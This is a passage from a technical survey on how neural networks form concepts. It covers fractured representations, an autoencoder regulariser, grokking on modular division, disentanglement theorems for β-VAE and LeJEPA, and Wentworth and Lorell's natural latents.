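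Single neurons and weights may be the wrong units to examine, because the trained network could represent the same regular features in combinations of neurons. Braun and colleagues had shown that mixing the hidden activations can leave a network's output unchanged. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, but the patterns looked only slightly more orderly. When they varied random combinations of weights, the skull still changed coherently in the evolved network but not in the trained one.

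### Whether the comparison is fair

The evolved networks had several advantages besides evolution, including the order in which they discovered features. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry arose between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and every later picture inherited it. People like symmetric pictures and kept choosing them. The trained network was trained only on the finished skull, and nothing in its loss favoured finding the symmetry first.

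The evolved networks also never had to match a given picture, and evolution does badly too when it has to. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011), which Kumar and colleagues cite, used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures without human choices. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Whether the search has a fixed target may therefore matter more than whether it uses evolution or gradient descent. Earle and colleagues have since rerun Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, but they studied the variety of the pictures, not the insides of the networks.

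The evolved network's third advantage was its sparse wiring. The conversion to ordinary layers let the trained network connect every neuron to all those in the next layer. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved wiring, randomised the remaining weights and trained the network again. Many hidden neurons became left-right symmetric, although the result was sensitive to the training settings and the network was less orderly than the original. Some of the fracture therefore seems to come from having too many connections.

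The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the two learning methods. But it shows that, for the same picture and the same layers, there are weights with much more regular internal patterns, and that ordinary training did not find them. That is enough reason to look for a criterion that would find them.

### An autoencoder in the loss

In *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues propose rewarding regular internal patterns. They add a second network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO). It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so the reconstruction error measures irregularity.

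The method has two versions. In the first, the autoencoder receives one neuron's activations across the inputs, which for a picture network is the neuron's own picture. In the second, it receives a whole layer's activations for a single input. Sheppard and colleagues first rescale each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise the main network could lower the error by shrinking its activations.

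Let **r**ₖ be one of the *K* patterns in the first version, **r̂**ₖ its reconstruction and *n* the number of inputs. The auxiliary loss is the mean squared error

*L*_aux = (1/*Kn*) Σₖ ‖**r̂**ₖ − **r**ₖ‖²,

and the main network minimises

*L*_task + λ(*t*) *L*_aux.

The factor λ(*t*) starts at zero and rises to a fixed value, which gives the network time to begin fitting the data. Each training step then proceeds in this order:

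1. The main network processes a batch of inputs, and the autoencoder reconstructs the rescaled activations.
2. The program updates the main network to lower the combined loss, while the autoencoder's weights stay fixed.
3. The program updates the autoencoder, while the main network stays fixed, using only the activations that it reconstructed best.

The third step is selective because an autoencoder trained on everything would mainly learn to reconstruct irregular patterns, which cause the largest errors. The pressure on the main network to change those patterns would then fade.

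A low auxiliary loss is an informal criterion for a unified factored representation. Two experiments support it, but no theorem shows that a network with a low auxiliary loss has such a representation.

### The butterfly

In the first experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly with and without the autoencoder. The first version of the autoencoder had to compress each neuron's picture of 65,536 pixels into two numbers, with some help from labels for the neuron's layer and type of function. The two regularised networks they show have many more symmetric neurons than the ordinary one, but both drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

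The quality of the interior varied with the random starting weights, and poor starting weights or settings produced networks that drew the butterfly badly. Sheppard and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The successful networks also suggest that regularity is a proxy for the intended concept. In the first version, many neurons show nearly the same regular picture. This is a natural way to satisfy the loss, because a set of similar pictures is easy to describe with two numbers. But the loss doesn't reward a factored network, which would assign the wings and the body to different neurons. Kumar and colleagues also distinguished regularity from factoring, writing that the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for a wink. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) also treats the two as different quantities, and evolved images under one reward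 for structure and under another for structure built from parts.

Sheppard and colleagues do not report any weight sweeps, which could show whether the regularised networks have separate controls. Their evidence is how the neurons look, which is almost exactly what the loss rewards.

### Putting a number on fracture

Other researchers have tried to measure the regularity of the neurons' pictures instead of judging it by eye. Kevin Xu's thesis *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (2026) uses total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ.

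Do and colleagues turned the weight sweep into a score. Their program nudges each non-zero weight in turn, redraws the picture, and asks an AI model that interprets images whether it still shows, for example, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the answer is yes. Its obvious weakness is that a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes. It measures whether a change does harm, not whether it does something meaningful, like the wink.

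They used the score to test their own remedy, which repeatedly finds pairs of neurons in a layer with very similar pictures, removes one of each pair and retrains the rest. In one case this shrank a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons were clearly more symmetric. Three established pruning methods, which cut networks to the same number of weights, scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The new method scored at least 0.05 on each, and more with a better training algorithm. It deletes near-duplicates, which the autoencoder's first version tends to create, so the two remedies have opposite effects on duplication although both aim for the same kind of internal structure.

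Each picture also had its own best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks. How well a picture compresses as a PNG file predicted its best depth only to within about six layers, so a designer would still have to search for it.

The theoretical argument that Do and colleagues give for pruning has a gap. They say that at the ideal width and depth, almost every network that fits the data is built from reusable parts, so training is certain to find one. But in their own table of upper bounds, the share of such networks is at most 0.26% for a target with three parts, and lower for more complex targets. Pruning is therefore also an informal criterion.

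### Division modulo 97

The second experiment by Sheppard and colleagues used division modulo 97, a task where the network's interior should affect performance. In this arithmetic, *x*/*y* is the whole number *z* from 0 to 96 for which *z* × *y* leaves the same remainder as *x* after division by 97. For instance, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and was tested on the other half.

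Small transformers often learn this task by grokking, a pattern Power and colleagues described and named in 2022. The network soon answers every training problem correctly, but its accuracy on the other problems stays near zero for a long time before rising steeply. In one ordinary run, the network fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, shortens the delay.

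Sheppard and colleagues counted the steps until a network solved 99% of the test problems. They applied the autoencoder either to neurons or to attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly the transformer draws on each earlier position. They also tried an untrained, random autoencoder and one trained on every activation instead of only the best-reconstructed ones. The table gives the median over eight runs. If some runs did not generalise, the number that did is in brackets.

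| What the autoencoder reconstructs | Selective | Random | Trained on everything | Selective, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | 92,000 | 79,000 | no median (1 of 8) |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | no median (1 of 8) | 38,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons for one problem | 31,000 | 41,000 | 59,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 33,000 | 41,000 | 16,000 |
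| No autoencoder | 98,000 | | | 1,255,000 |

The fastest version needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise as weight decay alone. When neither network used weight decay, it needed 1/114 as many, although two of its eight runs did not generalise within the 4-million-step limit. Applied to single neurons without weight decay, the method failed in seven of eight runs, while all eight ordinary networks eventually generalised.

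These figures count the transformer's training steps but not the computation needed to train and run the autoencoder. The fastest version needs an input for every possible problem, so its autoencoder has roughly 2.4 million weights, compared with 0.4 million in the transformer. The version that takes a layer's attention weights for one problem as input needs an autoencoder of only about 400 weights, and it was still 7.5 times faster than weight decay alone. It also generalised in every run, which makes it the more practical choice.

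### What faster generalisation is evidence of

A network that has only memorised the training problems fails the test problems, and the autoencoder never sees the test answers. The test is therefore independent of the criterion, unlike the appearance of the butterfly network's neurons. The test results show that the auxiliary loss helps a network find a general rule.

This result does not show that the regularised network ends up with better concepts. The ordinary networks reached the same accuracy later, and by then the neurons in the one that Sheppard and colleagues examined also had highly regular patterns. They do not compare the internals of ordinary and regularised networks after both have generalised, so the two may well have learned the same solution.

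Methods that set no criteria for representations can also speed up learning. Weight decay alone cut the steps from 1,255,000 to 98,000, a factor of 13. *Grokfast* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) amplifies the slowly changing part of the weight updates and, with weight decay, sped up grokking about 50 times in a different set-up. The factor of 12 also depends on the baseline, because Sheppard and colleagues tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error but fixed weight decay at 0.03.

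A good part of the gain comes from the bottleneck alone. The random autoencoder contains no learned model of regularity, yet when applied to a layer's attention weights it cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000. Selective training cut it to 13,000, so learning also helps. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that any narrow bottleneck pushes the network to treat all problems in a few shared ways.

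Teaching the networks new tasks would be a more telling test. Kumar and colleagues expect a unified factored representation to help a network learn further tasks without losing the old ones. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, as evidence that the evolved networks have this advantage, but leave the question open for networks regularised with an autoencoder.

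### Larger networks

The largest model Sheppard and colleagues tested is the two-layer transformer in the division experiment, which represents each token by 128 numbers. Their method currently assumes that inputs have a fixed length and that each position always plays the same role, which is not true of ordinary text. The version that follows one neuron across inputs also needs a slot for every possible input, so it cannot be used on language.

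It is also unclear how much fracture large models have. Kumar and colleagues give an early example from GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. It may have learned one procedure for adding things of any kind, or several separate procedures that together cover more cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

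Kumar and colleagues speculate that a network trained on many skulls might discover their common symmetry. In the closest experiment so far, Do and colleagues trained a single network to draw three pictures, but its neurons lost their clear meanings, even with pruning. However, different pictures have less in common than many skulls would, so a network trained on skulls might still discover the symmetry.

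*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect more order in transformers. If the data come from several independent parts, a network needs far fewer dimensions to track each part separately than to track all their combinations. With ten parts, each described by a vector of three numbers, the combined description has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, dimensions, while the separate ones need only 20 in total. The paper hypothesizes that each part occupies its own set of directions in the activations, at right angles to the others. These directions need not line up with single neurons, so a network could be factored this way and still look tangled to anyone who inspects it neuron by neuron.

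## Statistical independence: an informal goal and the theorem against it

The autoencoder loss in the butterfly experiment rewarded regular neurons, but it did not reward handling the wings and the body separately. An older line of research aimed at that separation directly. For example, a program might draw pictures of a ball in a room lit by a lamp, varying only the height of the ball and the brightness of the lamp. Researchers call these two quantities factors of variation. They are latent variables because they explain how the pixels vary but are not recorded directly in them. A representation is disentangled if it has one internal variable per factor, so that moving the ball changes only one variable.

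A training loss cannot use the factors if nobody has labelled them, so researchers used statistical independence as a stand-in. The ball's height and the lamp's brightness vary independently, meaning that knowing one does not help in guessing the other. Researchers trained networks to have statistically independent internal variables and hoped that these would be the factors.

### The β-VAE loss

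Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, set out to find the independent factors behind raw images without any labels. They started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture *x* into a mean and a variance for each latent variable. The program draws a random value for each variable from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder tries to redraw the picture from these values, *z*. In the notation of *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), training maximises

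E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β *D*_KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, *q*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for this picture, and *p*(*z*) is a fixed target, a set of independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*_KL measures how far *q*(*z*|*x*) is from *p*(*z*). The weight of this penalty is β, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE and usually larger in a β-VAE.

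The penalty discourages the network from encoding information. For one variable with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A variable that doesn't depend on the picture has μ = 0 and σ² = 1, so its penalty is zero. A variable that encodes the ball's height to within σ = 0.1 has an average penalty of about 2.3. With β = 4 this becomes 9.2, and the network encodes the height only if doing so improves the reconstruction term by more than 9.2.

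*FAVAE* (2019) explains that the penalty, averaged over all pictures, splits into three parts: the information that the variables carry about the picture, the statistical dependence among the variables, and the mismatch between each variable and a standard Gaussian. A larger β reduces all three, so the variables become more independent but carry less information, which makes the reconstructions worse. Some later methods penalise the dependence separately, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines both kinds of penalty in one loss.

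No one had proved that independent variables would be the right ones. Higgins and colleagues recommended tuning β with a few weak labels or, without labels, by looking at the images. Disentanglement was thus an informal criterion, ultimately judged by eye.

### Rotating the factors by 45 degrees

Suppose that height *z*₁ and brightness *z*₂, suitably rescaled, are independent standard Gaussians. Now define two new variables,

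*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The new axes lie at 45 degrees to the *z*₁ and *z*₂ axes. Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables. The new variables are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, but each one mixes the factors. Raising *u*₁ lifts the ball and brightens the lamp, while raising *u*₂ lifts the ball and dims the lamp.

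No one can tell from the pictures which pair is the original. If the first drawing program computes a picture *g*(*z*₁, *z*₂), a second one can take *u*₁ and *u*₂ as inputs, compute *z*₁ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2, and then apply *g*. If the inputs to each program are independent standard Gaussians, both programs produce the same distribution of pictures.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the problem is general. For any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making each new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method trained only on the images must learn the same representation whether the original or the transformed variables generated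 them, so that representation is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

The theorem also holds for distributions that lack the Gaussian's rotational symmetry. If the two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and a rotation alone would be visible because it tilts the square. A nonlinear transformation avoids this. It converts each factor to a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and then converts each result back to a uniform variable. The point (0.80, 0.60), for example, moves to about (0.78, 0.66). The new pair fills the same square evenly, but each coordinate now depends on both factors.

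Learning can still succeed in practice, because a network's inductive bias may favour the right variables for the data. For instance, the encoder of a β-VAE has a separate variance for each latent variable, which can favour particular axes when the factors must be encoded with different precision. But the bias has to match how the pictures were produced, and a low loss does not confirm that it does.

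### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also measured how well such biases worked at the time. They trained models with six methods, including β-VAE, on seven sets of simple pictures, such as drawn shapes and rendered cars, whose factors were known. For each pairing of method and picture set, they used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They then rated each model with six disentanglement scores, all of which need the true factors.

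The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a run with a bad setting often outscored a run with a good one.

Reconstruction error and total loss did not consistently predict the scores, so someone without labels had no reliable way to find the lucky runs. Good settings also carried over poorly to other pictures and scores. Locatello and colleagues took the setting with the best score, used it to train a model with a new seed, and compared that model with a randomly chosen one. It did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the pictures and score stayed the same, 59.3% when the pictures changed, and 54.9% when both changed, which is little better than chance.

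The penalties did not even make the means of the encoder's distributions independent, and the means are what people use as the representation in practice. The penalties acted on values sampled from those distributions. As the penalty grew, the sampled values became less correlated, but the means became more dependent on each other for all but one of the methods.

Higher scores did not reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer examples, either. Locatello and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

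### Information that fixes the axes

Single, unlabelled pictures don't contain enough information to distinguish the ball's height and the lamp's brightness from mixtures of the two. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) list several kinds of additional information that earlier theorems use, including auxiliary variables, dependence over time, interventions and sparse mechanisms.

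An auxiliary label does not have to name either factor. It might record only whether each picture shows day or night. Suppose that the lamp's brightness has variance 1 by day and 4 at night, while the ball's height has variance 1 at both times. At night the covariance of *u*₁ and *u*₂ is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the mixed variables are no longer independent. A learner that requires independence under each label can therefore reject the mixture and keep height and brightness, which are independent at both times.

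Paired observations help in a different way. If the lamp's brightness changes by one unit between two pictures and nothing else changes, *z*₂ changes by 1 and *z*₁ stays the same, but *u*₁ and *u*₂ both change by about 0.71. A learner that explains each change with as few variables as possible will choose height and brightness. Instead of waiting for such a pair to occur, an experimenter can produce one by turning up the lamp, which is an intervention. This method fails if the ball moves whenever the lamp changes.

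### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) shows the rotation problem especially clearly because it trains for the distribution in the example. It trains a network on several views of the same image, such as different crops of one photograph. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), meaning that it predicts the representation of one view from that of another without reconstructing pixels. One term of the loss, alignment, pulls the representations of the views together. Alignment alone would allow collapse, in which the network gives every image the same representation. A second term, SIGReg, counters this by pushing the distribution of representations across images towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction.

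SIGReg projects the representations onto many random directions and checks whether the values along each one look like a standard Gaussian, rather than comparing the full distribution with its target directly. If the values along every possible direction followed a standard Gaussian, the full distribution would have to be the isotropic Gaussian.

The coordinates of this cloud are independent, which is the goal of disentanglement losses. But the coordinates along any other set of perpendicular axes are independent too. Rotating the representation also keeps all distances between views the same, so neither term of the loss favours height and brightness over *u*₁ and *u*₂.

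This does not harm Balestriero and LeCun's goal of a representation that would serve tasks nobody had chosen yet, since a linear probe can undo a rotation: (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 gives the height back. They prove that if the variance differs between directions, a regularised linear probe has a larger systematic error on some task. Unequal variances also increase random error. For two directions with variance 1 each, the uncertainty of an ordinary linear probe's coefficients is proportional to 1/1 + 1/1 = 2. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same total, it is proportional to 1/1.8 + 1/0.2, or about 5.6. The largest network they trained this way had 1.8 billion weights, and a linear classifier on a smaller one reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

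Klindt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions the rotation is all that remains unknown. Suppose that the world has *N* independent standard Gaussian latent variables *z*, and that the second view has latent variables

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are. The network must output exactly *N* numbers, distributed exactly as the target. Then the expected squared distance between the two views' representations is at least 2(1 − ρ)*N*, and it reaches this minimum only if the representation is the true *z*, rotated or reflected.

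The proof uses the fact that nonlinear functions of *z* change more between views than linear ones. Any output is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73, so any nonlinear part increases the distance. Pairs therefore rule out all the nonlinear mixtures that the theorem of Locatello and colleagues allows, but not the rotations.

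Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds where the latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and receive additive noise. There, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear probe recovered up to 2,048 latent variables with an R² above 0.999. With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, but larger batches (more examples per training step) restored it.

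### A theorem for individual factors

To remove the rotation as well, *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) searches for the rotation that gives the fewest links between the variables and the pixels they affect. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels. The lamp's brightness affects all of them, and the ball's height affects the 100 that the ball can pass over, which makes 1,100 links. Since *u*₁ and *u*₂ each involve both factors, each affects all 1,000 pixels, which makes 2,000 links.

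Their theorem says that this search recovers every latent variable up to order and sign, on three assumptions:

- The representation already equals the true latent variables up to a rotation, as in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues.
- No two latent variables affect exactly the same set of pixels. One set may lie inside the other, as with the ball and the lamp.
- The effects of different variables on a pixel never cancel out in a fixed proportion across all pictures.

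The second assumption would fail for the ball's height and colour. Both affect the same pixels, so any rotation of the two has the same number of links. In simulations with such a pair, the method recovered the two variables jointly but could not separate them, as the theory predicts.

In practice, the method estimates the links by local regression and minimises the sum of their absolute sizes instead of counting them. On rendered scenes, with networks trained from pixels, it separated the factors as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Zheng and colleagues have tested it only on simulated or rendered data, where they could ensure that the second assumption held.

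### Simple solutions to many tasks

A preference for simple solutions can also lead a learner to the right variables, if the learner has enough suitable tasks. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves this for latent variables that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. For example, *z*₂ has degree 1 and *z*₁*z*₂ has degree 2.

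One network might represent *z*₁ and *z*₂, while another represents *a* = *z*₁ and *b* = *z*₁*z*₂. Both hold the same information. If the task is to output *z*₂, the first network needs a function of degree 1, while the second needs *ab*, which has degree 2, because *ab* = *z*₁*z*₁*z*₂ = *z*₂. If the task is to output *z*₁*z*₂, the second network has the simpler solution.

Which representation is simpler therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are drawn evenly from all possible functions, no representation has an advantage on average. For the true latent variables to have an advantage, simple functions of them have to come up more often. Their main theorem assumes a process that first picks a maximum degree, with some chance of every value from 1 upwards, and then picks a task at random within that limit. As the number of tasks grows without bound,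 the learner with the lowest total degree recovers the latent variables up to order and sign.

When a learner is trained on a single task, a bias toward low complexity does not favor solutions that first compute the latent variables, because the simplest solution to the task is never more complex than they are. This agrees with Liu's view that nothing in planetary motion alone would lead a network to learn Newton's force rather than Kepler's ellipses.

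For a designer, the theorem is partly circular, because it recovers whichever variables make most of the tasks simple, and these are the intended ones only if the designer chose the tasks accordingly. The architecture must also suit this kind of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the functions that are simple for a network differ from those that the tasks favour, the network can learn a mixture. In a small experiment, they replaced half of a network's activation functions with *x* and *x*², and the network then extended polynomial curves beyond the training range much better. A transformer with the same change predicted the motion of colliding balls and thrown objects at unfamiliar speeds and sizes more accurately than an unmodified one, although both had almost no training error.

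### How parallel concept directions form

A weaker goal than disentanglement is for a concept to have the same direction in every context. For example, the step from the average representation of red circles to that of red squares should be parallel to the corresponding step from blue circles to blue squares. A shape probe trained only on red objects will then tend to work on blue ones. Rotating the whole representation preserves this property because rotation leaves angles unchanged.

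Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the equations for how this alignment develops in linear networks. They measure it by α, the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 when they are parallel. The inputs and the targets may each contain a part that depends on shape and a part that depends on the combination of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of the second relative to the first. With one hidden layer, training ends at

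α = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target)).

If the two parts are equally strong in the inputs, ν_input is 1. With clean labels for shape and colour, ν_target is 0 and α reaches 1. With ν_target = 0.04, α is 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees. Adding layers brings the final α closer to its value for the targets, and six hidden layers would raise it to 0.88 here. With small starting weights, α can stay close to 1 for a long time before it falls to the same final value, so the measured α can depend on when training stops.

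These results assume balanced data with two concepts and a last layer that is always optimal. They also show that in networks with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, clean targets no longer guarantee parallel directions, and the structure of the inputs matters more. Small image networks that violated several of these assumptions still showed the predicted effects of depth and starting weights.

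### Whether large models meet the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone cannot show whether the latent variables of the real world are Gaussian, but they argue that many relevant quantities are sums of many small influences, which tend to be Gaussian. Their test with a simulated robot arm shows how much the distribution can matter. When they drew the angles of the arm's two joints from a Gaussian, the representation matched the angles up to a linear map with an R² of 0.95. When the pictures came from the movements of a trained controller, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the variation in the representation. These movements broke several assumptions at once, so the drop is not due to the shape of the distribution alone.

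The other main assumption, that the representation is Gaussian, can be tested, and it fails on ImageNet. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the representations of trained LeJEPA networks vary in far fewer effective dimensions than they have coordinates. One reason is that SIGReg is a weak test at ordinary batch sizes. When they optimised batches of 256 representations with 64 coordinates while confining them to 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches still passed SIGReg as isotropic. Checking more random directions did not help, but larger batches did.

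Klindt and colleagues have a version of their theorem for networks that only approximately meet its conditions. Its error bound grows with the square of the distance between the actual covariance matrix and the ideal one. For a cloud that fills 32 of 64 dimensions evenly, this distance is 8, so the bound is at least 64, which is as large as the total variance of the latent variables. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this case. However, a low effective dimension may be harmless if the network has more outputs than the world has latent variables. Klindt and colleagues' simulations produced the same pattern under that condition.

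The two terms of the LeJEPA loss also conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a representation is independent of its direction, but Das and Chaudhari show that alignment favours shorter representations for ambiguous images, whose views disagree more. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet was 78.9% with SIGReg, 81.0% with the separate penalties, and 80.0% when a further penalty enforced independence between length and direction. Relaxing the Gaussian target therefore improved the representation of real photographs for its original purpose, even though the identifiability theorem assumes that target.

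The true latent variables behind photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues used nine annotated properties instead. Linear probes on a LeJEPA network identified these properties with an average accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 65.6% for probes on DINOv2, an image model trained on many more pictures, and 55.5% for probes on raw pixels. LeJEPA makes such properties easier to identify, but the result is far from the near-perfect recovery in the simulations.

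Language models at least loosely satisfy one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, because predicting the next word involves many different tasks. It is unknown whether most of these tasks are simple functions of the concepts a designer has in mind. The work of Yang and colleagues suggests a further difficulty, because the next word in a text is partly random and so is a much noisier target than a label for shape or colour.

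Yang and colleagues used Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, to check one of their theory's predictions, that activation functions weaken the alignment of concept directions. For 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation, they removed the activation function from the processing block just before the point of measurement. The directions became more parallel for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred equally well or better for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

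## Natural latents and condensation: concepts different learners should share

Disentanglement theorems concern whether a learner will recover the true latent variables, but photographs and text may have no single true set. Another line of research examines which concepts two learners must share if they predict the same data equally well. A designer could then aim for a shared concept without knowing how the data arose.

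### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In this research, an abstraction is a summary of one part of the world that keeps the information relevant to other parts and drops the rest. A gear has a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all anyone needs to predict how it will move other gears. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that small summaries like this capture most of the information relevant to distant parts of the world, that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and that a wide variety of learning systems will come to use them too.

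Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite how babies learn words as evidence that different learners form similar concepts. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, so it must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. The hypothesis still allows concepts to depend on experience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would quickly form one in a snowy place.

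If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, a network trained only to predict would learn many human concepts, perhaps including what people value, and developers would mainly have to direct the network towards those concepts. AI safety theorist Abram Demski counts this among the best safety arguments but calls such arguments "still highly informal". Wentworth and Lorell have formalised one step of this argument by stating when one learner's concept must be a function of another's.

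### Mediation and redundancy

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the data, such as two regions of a picture, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be independent given Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The second, redundancy, requires each part to determine Λ by itself:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

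Mediation means Λ contains everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy means it contains nothing else. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent between two distant regions. Measuring either region reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region carry almost no information about those in the other.

Both conditions usually hold only approximately, with errors measured in bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy). The mediation error is the information *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share given Λ. The redundancy error is *H*(Λ | *X*ᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

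Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, because someone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. It is only approximately redundant, since estimating it from either batch leaves an error of up to about 0.016. By a rough calculation, one batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds only half a bit.

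The median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, has the opposite strengths. The two batches nearly always have the same median, so its redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. But it is a poor mediator, because a variable with two values can hold at most one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the batches share.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. In the exact case, the proof is short. Suppose that Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each of them alone determines another variable, so that Λ′ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Given Λ, *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they are constant. So Λ determines Λ′.

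In the approximate case, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin, this bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias almost determines the median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so two natural latents over the same data determine each other. This uniqueness result also leads to a guarantee about translation between learners. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. No weaker condition on her latent would guarantee this, because Bob might use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, so hers must be a function of each.

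The guarantee doesn't apply when no natural latent exists. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are single bits that agree 90% of the time. Only a constant can be computed exactly from either bit alone, and a constant explains none of the 0.53 bits of information they share. Using *X*₁ as the latent explains all the shared information, but knowing *X*₂ still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about *X*₁. The correlated Gaussian views that Klindt and colleagues analysed have the same problem, because only a constant can be computed exactly from either view.

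Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem applies to variables in a learner's probabilistic model, which are not necessarily activations in a network. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data, and the error bound worsens as the number of parts grows. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 parts.

### Sorting information by question

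A single natural latent describes what all parts of the data share, but a full model of the world needs many concepts, each relevant to only some parts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with how to divide information into such concepts.

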